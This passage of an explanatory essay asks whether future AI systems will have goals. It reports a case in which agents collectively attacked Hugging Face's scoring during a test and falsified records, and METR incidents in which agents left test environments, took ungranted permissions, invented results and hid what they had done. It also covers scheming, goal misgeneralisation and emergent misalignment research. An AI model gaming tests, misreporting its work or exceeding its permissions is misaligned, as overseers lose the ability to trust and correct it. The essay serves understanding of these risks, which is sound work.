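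The second reading is that the agents had their own goal of helping one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, or end their run, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for the group, but did so after others urged it to. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

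Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses a related behaviour, where models protect other models from being shut down, often without any explicit incentive. At Hugging Face, however, agents also persuaded one another to end their runs, so they were protecting the group's project rather than each other.

The agents' helpfulness may have a more ordinary explanation. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and an agent may have treated another agent's message as an instruction. Many of the agents that gave up their own runs had also concluded that they had already ruined their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. Helpfulness toward other agents would still be a learned goal that nobody meant to apply here.

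Agents also influenced one another, the difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard raise with their two mice. Over 90% of the agents active on the shared board during the attack joined it, most of them quickly. Joining because hundreds of others were doing so is weaker evidence of an agent's own goals than coming up with the idea alone.

None of this is good evidence that a system has chosen its own goal. The closest case is an agent that weighs its own prospects against the group's and decides in the group's favor. But that agent is settling a conflict between two aims it already has, and neither aim seems to have come from reflecting on what was worth pursuing. On Shea's account, even goals that the developers never intended would be imposed from outside.

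The investigators acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it was deceiving them. The investigators didn't check the list of motives in detail. At least 7% of the records contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except in the places they marked.

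Written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to why a model acts, so Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning at least agrees with what the agents did, because they stopped pursuing the attack when it turned up nothing useful about the scoring.

### How common is this?

The Decoder reports that by May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. In some incidents, agents left their test environments or took permissions they hadn't been given. In others, they invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

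The count shows that the Hugging Face attack wasn't unique. But we can't calculate how often agents behave this way, because nobody has said how many tasks they carried out without incident. The count also doesn't separate cases by motive. An agent may invent a result to please its user, pass a check or finish early, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with access to the models involved. The researchers could then repeat the situation with one thing changed, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did when they moved the shutdown to the end of the task. For the Hugging Face incident, they could give the same model tasks it can solve. Agents that cared only about passing would have little reason to look for other agents, while agents that wanted to help would keep answering messages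 after finishing their own work. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because OpenAI told them the research model was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers.

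## Might the first general systems be unlike human minds, or have no goals at all?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on language models that a company had set to work on long tasks, but the builders of the first AGI might use their system differently. One objection to the argument for AI goals is that general ability could arrive in systems that have none. Another is that an AGI may have goals or ways of thinking so foreign to us that comparisons with people will mislead. People often raise both objections at once, although a system without goals can't have strange ones. We needn't worry about the robot's barricade if an AGI has no goals, but an AGI with strange goals may still put one up, and we will find that harder to predict.

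### Tools that stop at the answer

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend the institute, a charity concerned with dangers from AI. He complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one. If he dislikes that route, he can change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking him into taking it would serve.

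Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they already have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows a person the action, its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can build a system that calculates but doesn't act. A tool version of the box-moving robot would display the expected totals, 75 boxes if it carries on and 90 if it barricades the door first, and wait for its owner to decide. The owner would presumably choose to carry on.

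He also answered the objection that a tool might do something dangerous to gather data. He wrote that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He replied that a tool could become a better tool through a set number of rounds of improvement when people argued that only a self-improving agent could become an AGI.

However, the owner has to understand the list. A plan for running a company might have ten thousand steps, including the equivalent of the barricade in the middle with an unremarkable name. The search would include that step because of its high score, even if the tool had no wish to deceive. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a system built to answer questions well might give answers that lead its users to ask easier ones.

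### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) suggested that general intelligence might come from a large pool of systems that each do limited tasks, rather than from a single system. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. Some of the tasks would be to work out what a customer needs, then design, train and test a new system to provide it. The pool could learn to do almost anything, but no system in it would need a goal beyond its current task.

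Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know about psychology, history, chemistry and sport, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Gathering resources or guarding its off switch wouldn't improve the translation, and developers who want quality at low cost would train it not to waste effort on them. He drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have a very small goal.

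This argument is convincing for translation, for the same reason that a robot with one box to move has no use for a barricade. It is harder to apply to running a company, which has no natural end. Drexler would divide such work into limited tasks and leave the large choices to people. He expected competition to push people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI systems, but saw much less pressure to hand over strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice.

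Drexler saw several ways that agents with goals could still arise. Interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to. People might also deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. He imagined a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that prices will fall, then crash a power grid to make them fall.

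He doubted that training a single system on a comprehensive range of very different tasks would have any compelling advantage, but that is roughly how developers now make large language models, and the same model can translate, write software and discuss an illness. He was more accurate about how people would use these systems, since companies often start a copy of a model for one job and shut it down when the job is done.

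### Predictors that play characters

Language models suggested another way to have ability without goals. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, looked mainly at models trained only to predict text. If the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, such a model continues it as a helpful assistant would. If the conversation turns into a love triangle, the model may play the rejected lover. Science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a model can play that role too.

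An actor usually knows the part in advance, but the model settles it along the way. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas the model never picks one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive and is bigger than a car. If the player gives up, the model may say the object was a bridge. If the player then regenerates that reply, it may say an airliner instead.

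They therefore separate the *simulator*, which is the model together with the procedure that picks each token, from the characters it produces, or *simulacra*. They credit this idea to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who set it out in 2022. A character can act as if it has beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and in their view the polite assistant does not conceal a scheming agent. To get useful work from such a system, a user sets up a character who would do the work, such as a careful chemist, and stops the simulation when the work is finished.

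Shanahan and colleagues say that once a character can act, the difference between a model acting for itself and role-playing a character that does starts to look "a little moot". If a model with access to email plays an AI that fears for its life, the threats it sends are real. They also point out that a model playing twenty questions could fix its object by writing it down where the other player can't see it. Agents now keep similar notes about their plans, so a goal can persist for as long as the notes are kept.

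Further training with reinforcement learning on long tasks also strengthens whichever character completes them, and after enough of it, much the same persistent character may appear whatever the prompt. We could say that the Claude models that mislabelled records had a goal, or that they were reliably playing a character who had it, but the labels are wrong in both cases.

*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* argues that even a pure predictor might come to affect the world. Suppose a model produces a very clear explanation of a formula. Students learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model. Training then strengthens whatever computation produced the explanation, because that computation now predicts the text better. The model's output has changed the world to fit its predictions, even though no part of the process had that as a goal.

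### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather deliberately build a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect uncertainty about which theory is right.

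Scientists could use it to speed up their research, and it could also act as a guardrail on agents. Suppose an agent asks to push boxes against the corridor door, and the rule is to block any plan with more than a 2% chance of hurting someone. The Scientist AI has two theories. It thinks it 90% likely that only the caretaker uses the door, in which case the risk is 1%. It thinks it 10% likely that the door is a fire exit, in which case the risk is 30%. The overall risk is

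0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039,

or about 4%, so it blocks the plan. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have reported 1% and let the plan through.

Someone could still use the Scientist AI as the world model of an agent with a goal, by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to bring about some result and having a program carry out the answer. Training could also give the system a goal if it scores the system on forecasts of events that its own answers affect, as with the bank that fails because it was forecast to fail. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their system would stop others from building agents, which is partly why they offer it as a guardrail.

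### What people built instead

Companies now sell language model agents widely, and Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents describes them well. The model writes a command as text, and a separate, fairly simple program runs it and returns the result to the model. Removing that program, or requiring a person to approve each command, turns the agent back into something like a tool. People could have used the models as tools, but they chose agents for the economic reasons Branwen had given. Karnofsky was right that a general system doesn't have to be an agent, but he was wrong to expect tools to be the norm.

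The language model inside today's agents is also less transparent than the tool he had in mind. Google Maps gives each route a score that a programmer can look up. A language model can list options with reasons, but that list is also output and may not match the calculation that led to the choice.

Drexler still thinks that people can organise very capable AI without giving it lasting goals. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he describes an arrangement in which some systems draft plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. He argues that anyone who says capable AI must become a dangerous agent has to show this for every design, while he needs only one design that stays within bounds.

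That is a good reply to the claim that an AGI *must* have goals. But we can't infer from it what the first AGIs will be like, because one company that prefers agents is enough to produce an AGI with goals. Drexler accepts that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways, and that they learn some of this from text about people who want power and a long life. He worries more that developers select AI systems for pleasing people, much as breeders select dogs, and that a system could do great harm by being very good at it.

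Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at political forecasting. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also think people would notice a system misunderstanding its goal in small jobs before trusting it with large ones. For example, nobody would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips when told to fetch them quickly.

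This point is sound for crude mistakes but weaker for goals that can fit every early test, such as fetching red things. The Hugging Face attack also happened *during* a test, mostly with an unreleased model.

Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they didn't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025, they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI advancing very fast. Both sides agreed that an AGI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and who will stay in charge, which leaves open whether such an AGI would have goals.

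### How different could an AGI be?

The usual argument that an AGI will be strange begins with the *space of possible minds*. Human minds vary, but they all run on similar brains that evolution shaped for similar lives. Bostrom pictured them as a tiny cluster in a vast space of possible minds. Drexler in turn places minds of every kind in a tiny cluster within a larger space of intelligent systems. To him, even the abstract "rational agent" seems modelled on a person, because it keeps the role of decision-maker and removes only the human details.

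He supports this with differences between organisms and AI systems. A person learns from one life, while thousands of self-driving cars can pool what they learn from driving. Training another doctor takes years, but copying a trained model takes one download. An animal has to keep itself alive from day to day, whereas a model can sit unused on a disk for a year without harm.

The size of the space of possible minds doesn't show where the first AGI will fall in it, though. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but bookshops sell very little gibberish because people choose what to print. Developers don't pick minds at random either. They train models on human writing and on tasks that people want done, which makes the models more like us. Other parts of training make them less like us, and even models trained on a great deal of human writing chose their goals differently from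 people in the potion game.

AI abilities are uneven, which is the clearest evidence so far that the first general systems may be unlike human minds. Recent models can finish software projects that would take a person a week, yet METR's staff found them worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many people call this profile *jagged*. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can with code. If AI keeps developing this way, a system that has just reached human level at its weaker tasks will already far exceed human level at others, so the first AGI probably won't resemble a capable human colleague.

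Uneven abilities affect the argument for goals in two ways. A system might lack one ability that long plans need, such as keeping track of its aims for a month, and this would limit it until somebody gave it a better memory. But being clumsy at some tasks doesn't make a system harmless. An agent might be an excellent hacker even if it couldn't keep a simple diary, a weakness that would make a person unlikely to succeed as a burglar.

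### Could an AGI be built like a brain?

Some researchers expect general intelligence to resemble ours more closely. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) takes animals as the model. He argues that even a robot waiter would need to set its own sub-goals, because nobody can foresee everything that happens in a restaurant. He also thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a hierarchy of drives, with self-preservation at the bottom.

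The argument about sub-goals, which also applied to the box-moving robot, holds up well. The argument about drives depends partly on his definition, under which a generally intelligent agent exploits its environment *on its own behalf*. Anyone who defines general intelligence by the tasks a system can do has no reason to accept that requirement. Language model agents already do long and varied work without hunger or anything obviously like it, though mostly on computers, where conditions are more orderly than in a restaurant.

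Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, separates ability from drives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns to model the world and plan. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that reward things like food and company and penalise pain. Byrnes thinks engineers may discover how the learning system works and build an AGI on the same principles, but they would have to supply the rewards themselves.

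A brain-like AGI could think in a recognisably human way and still want things that no human wants. Copying our planning wouldn't automatically copy our sympathy, which Byrnes traces to inborn circuits that researchers don't yet understand. So an AGI's similarity to the brain isn't enough reason to expect it to be kind, or to want status or revenge.

Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to AGI. But they have improved a lot since 2022 without his two-part design, which makes it less likely that the first AGI will be brain-like in his sense. His central point, that a system's method of learning doesn't determine what it learns to pursue, also applies to systems that aren't brain-like.

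### A planner that doesn't think like us

The argument for goals does not depend on a human-like mind. AlphaGo pursued the goal of winning at Go without one. In March 2016, it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search combined the two to look ahead.

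On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any expert would have. Its network estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, but the stone proved useful much later, and AlphaGo won.

Other moves looked lazy because AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead. Its goal was to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time by one point, and another wins 80% of the time by twenty points. Many people would be drawn to the second, but AlphaGo would choose the first. A spectator who knew its goal could predict this pattern and the eventual winner, but not the individual moves.

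Its failures were unfamiliar too. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had also rated very unlikely, and AlphaGo replied with a series of moves that experts considered plainly bad. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) notes that AlphaStar, a later program that beat professionals at StarCraft II, a video game where each player sees only part of what is happening, also played in a very unorthodox style. Planning toward a goal evidently doesn't require human-like thinking. But neither program had any information about the world outside its game, so their play doesn't show whether a planner that thinks unlike a human would resist being switched off.

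### Which human assumptions does the argument need?

Much of what we associate with having goals comes from being animals. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says the word "goal" covers two very different things, the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, and the goals of digital systems, which are narrow and depend on context. He adds that a language model will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

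The argument for goal pursuit can do without most of the animal version, but each part leaves something behind that it does need:

| Human assumption | What the argument can drop | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One self | A single, continuous "I" | Something that keeps the steps directed at the same result |
| Lasting desires | Wants that persist for years | A goal that lasts as long as the plan |
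| Fear of death | Any dislike of being switched off | A world model in which being off prevents the result |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without a single self. Something still has to keep such agents working toward the same goal, whether notes, a message from another agent or a pattern in the network. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to check whether it stores and stabilises a goal or only appears to. For example, someone could delete an agent's notes halfway through a job and see whether it returns to the same goal. If models' failures are as scattered as some of the "hot mess" experiments suggest, many systems may drift away from it instead.

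A desire doesn't have to last for years either. The box-moving robot needs its goal only until evening, which is long enough to make the barricade worthwhile. If it forgot the goal every ten minutes and nobody reminded it, it would never finish the barricade. Boudry's idle model is harmless in the same way, but it stops being idle when a program prompts it again after every step.

The robot's reason for keeping the caretaker out doesn't involve fear either, but it requires the robot to understand its place in the world. Results must also affect what the system does, either because it compares options as it acts or because training has already favoured the behaviour that works. A translation system that knows all about off switches, but bases its choices only on the sentence in front of it, meets the first requirement but not the second.

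*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues we can. A computer may well not want anything in the way a thirsty person wants water. But by Dennett's standard, "AlphaGo wants to win" is still useful shorthand because it helps us predict what AlphaGo will do, unlike "AlphaGo wants to be famous."

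## Can anyone predict which goals a future system will have?

Saying that AlphaGo wants to win is useful because its builders chose that goal and made it public. The first AGI will probably be a large trained network, and nobody writes the goals of such a network. One objection is that if we can't predict what an AGI will want, we can't predict what it will do either, so we learn very little from the argument that it will pursue goals.

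### Moves, results and goals

Yudkowsky (2008, *Belief in Intelligence*) asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky couldn't foresee either player's moves, and he would have guessed the same move for both because he could only look for the best move himself. But he could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can still be confident of getting there.

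The passenger's confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well and knows the city. If the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party, the passenger will be wrong about the destination, even if the friend drives well. If the friend doesn't know the city, they may end up anywhere.

A reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, although the ball is sure to end up in the hole at the bottom. But a driver who meets a closed road looks for another route, while a ball that finds the hole covered by a plank comes to rest on the plank.

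*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can exactly and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions as the system and so would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

The proof rules out only perfect prediction. A beginner can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, even though the beginner can't play at that level. Yampolskiy accepts that we can do better than chance, and that the developers of chess and Go programs knew their programs would try to win. He worries about the steps a system would take to reach its goal, because most ways of reaching a good result have bad side effects. For example, the friend might drive along the pavement to get the passenger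 to the flight on time.

Minai adds that a generally intelligent agent would keep learning, so its values could change after it was deployed. Not knowing an AGI's goal is a bigger problem than not knowing what actions it will take, and experiments on small agents show how people can fail to know an agent's goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

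They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. It can happen even if the reward is exactly right. They found it in other games too:

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
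| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agent that chose the gem is a real version of the robot that fetches red things. The agent that collected keys is more like the robot that went back to its charger, because keys were useful only for opening chests and it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

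Someone who had seen only CoinRun's training levels could have made a fair guess at which goals the agent might learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that correlate with the reward in training but are easier to learn, because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. The obvious candidates in CoinRun are reaching the coin, the wall behind it or the right-hand side of the screen.

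It would have been harder to guess which goal the agent would learn. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, which suggests that it had learned to associate the wall with reward. The actor still kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 trials.

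Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety in training, and relied on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent practised on the new levels without any information about reward and learned to go for the coin. All these remedies need levels where the coin is not at the end. Such levels are easy to make once somebody has thought of them, but the trainers of an AGI would have to think of every such case that matters.

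### Six guesses about one system

An AGI's trainers might still be able to list the likely goals. In *AI Goals Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) considered what an imagined system called Agent-3 would want. Agent-3 can do the work of a human research engineer. Its developers train it mostly on tasks such as coding, and less on following a set of written principles. Three of the scenario's authors guessed how likely each kind of goal was to play a prominent part in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds could do so at once, so the guesses can add up to more than 100%.

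| Possible goal | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the written principles | The developers use them in training | Training may reward seeming honest over being honest | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| To do what the developers meant | Agent-3 understands human intentions | It can understand an intention without adopting it | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some principles are easier to train than others | A system with the wrong goals may not think in terms of the principles at all | 70%, 40%, 50% |
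| To get reward or a high score | Trying to get reward may be the best way to get it | Most people aren't obsessed with their own reward | 50%, 5%, 20% |
| Something that went along with reward, such as gaining resources | This happens in small agents and happened in human evolution | The intended goals also go along with reward | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Something else, such as a role from science fiction | Most possible goals are in this group | It is hard to say why training would produce any particular one | 50%, 90%, 50% |

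Training could distort a goal such as "always be honest". If a strict reading slows Agent-3 down or lowers its ratings, training may gradually favour a looser reading that allows true but misleading statements. Agent-3 might still describe itself as honest and be right by its own understanding of the word.

Kokotajlo also describes how a means could become an end. At first, a system might gather resources because it reasons each time that they will help with its task. This reasoning takes computation, so training may gradually remove it and leave only the habit of gathering resources.

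All three authors thought it at least 80% likely that Agent-3's goals would depend on its circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that normally maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if an obvious disaster struck all around it. Someone who had watched the company only in ordinary times would wrongly expect it to keep maximising profit during the disaster.

Three people who worked on the same scenario, and imagined the same system, put the probability that its goal would be getting reward at 5%, 20% and 50%. These numbers are guesses, and the disagreement between them is probably more informative than any one of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be pursuing a passing score, which is some evidence for the higher figures, but it is only one case.

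### Counting the possible goals

Some writers try to predict a system's goals by counting the possible goals that would lead it to perform well in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. A system that wants to count grains of sand a century from now has a reason to give good answers today, so that it survives training with that goal intact. A system that performs well for other reasons needs a more specific goal, such as doing the task or getting the reward. So more of the possible systems that score well are schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

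Carlsmith is more convinced by the looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this is "not especially principled". People often reason the same way about unintended goals in general. They argue that many goals fit the training data but few are what the trainers wanted, so the trainers will probably get a different one.

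Belrose and Pope (2024, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*) reply by showing that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Two numbers of up to four digits can be paired in 100 million ways. In one experiment, researchers taught a network to add by training it on 992 of these pairs. Almost every rule that gets those 992 sums right gets nearly all the others wrong. Counting the rules would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but it could do sums it had never seen. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training tends not to find such networks.

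Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The puzzle is to work out how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

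- If we choose its two ends at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose its distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its own set of possibilities as equally likely. Similarly, counting possible goals may give a different answer from counting possible networks, and neither count describes how training works. In the post's comparison with biology, hardly any of the DNA that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but selection can produce legs without much difficulty.

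One reply to Belrose and Pope is that a better count would give more weight to simple rules. A simple rule leaves much of the network free to vary, so more networks follow it. This count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, but it doesn't predict that a network will learn what its trainers want unless that is also simple. The comparison with addition is weakest for schemers. A network that had learned the wrong rule for addition would fail on new sums, whereas a schemer would pass new tests as long as it thought passing would help it.

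The counting argument is a reason not to treat good results in training as proof that a system has the intended goal. It doesn't establish how likely an unintended goal is, because that depends on which goals training favours. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a number that low, and they only briefly sketch their direct evidence against scheming.

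They also doubt that finding an objective inside a system would tell us what the system will do. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, then picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It probably wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, because the second program has only learned what safe plans usually look like. To predict either result, we would need to know how the second program rates plans as well as what it is supposed to rate.

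### How far can trainers steer a model?

Developers can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, but they can't reliably predict how far a change will spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions.

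The effect disappeared when users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. So the code alone doesn't explain what the model learned. It may have learned what kind of character would secretly give people insecure code, and then behaved like that character in other situations.

Training that changes behaviour beyond the situations it covers can also help developers. In *Teaching Claude why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which the models themselves faced a fictional dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

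More often, it seems, the effects of training don't spread far enough. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended goals and values) "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers can test an existing model to see how far its training generalizes. They can't test a system they haven't built, and even thorough tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Kokotajlo suggests that some AGIs may have consistent goals only in situations similar to their training. In other situations, they might still act very competently, but toward goals that depend on chance details.

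### Predicting the means without knowing the ends

The usual answer to the objection is that instrumental convergence lets us predict some of an AGI's sub-goals without knowing its final goal. Yampolskiy agrees, and calls instrumental goals universal. The philosopher Gallow tests this idea in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds that much less of it is true than its supporters think.

He points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Becoming a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try, because it would take too much time and he might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

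Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. For every complete way the world could go, he draws a random number for how much Sia wants it. Each draw is independent and has the same average. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value. If she has only two options, we can't predict her choice, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds three tendencies.

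**She tends to leave less to chance.** If Gallow draws the numbers from a bell curve, the spread of the values that Sia might put on an option is proportional to

√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes).

This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. Averaging two random numbers makes extreme values rarer, so the coin toss is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. If Sia can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, she will pick the toss about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%.

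In Gallow's model, an agent tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep her present desires and then choose A or B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. She cares about whether she changes, so there are three possible results: she keeps her desires and chooses A, keeps them and chooses B, or changes them and chooses A. If Gallow draws the values she places on these results at random, all in the same way, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, preserving one's desires gets the most support from this model, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

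**She tends to keep her options open.** Suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and the offers stop when she takes one. She will take the first prize only if she likes it best, so nine times out of ten she will wait.

Favoring choices that keep options open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, better reasoning, new technology or more resources. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would be likely to cause a catastrophe.

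Gallow's calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on how he draws the desires. Because each draw is independent, Sia might love a world with 90 boxes in room A and hate an otherwise identical world with 91. Very few goals that people would train for look like this. Such desires are more like the utility function we made up to fit the twitching robot. Gallow agrees that his choice of probabilities is the part to object to, and he asked a critic which ones he should use instead. He also sets aside the possibility that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

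If we know nothing about an AGI's goals, we can't predict much about its sub-goals. But we will usually know something, because developers train agents on long tasks and grade them by results. Whatever goals the agents learn are therefore likely to involve getting something done over time. Suppose all 100 boxes are red, and we don't know whether the box-moving robot has learned to fetch boxes or to fetch red things. With either goal, it can expect to move 75 things if it ignores the caretaker and 90 if it barricades the door. So even without knowing which goal it has, we can predict that it has a reason to barricade the door.

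It is harder to predict how far the robot would go. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it cares a little about the people who live in them. The robot might likewise care a little about the caretaker, and that could be enough to stop it from hurting him to keep the door shut. If its main goal were to do whatever the caretaker said, it would have no reason to build the barricade.
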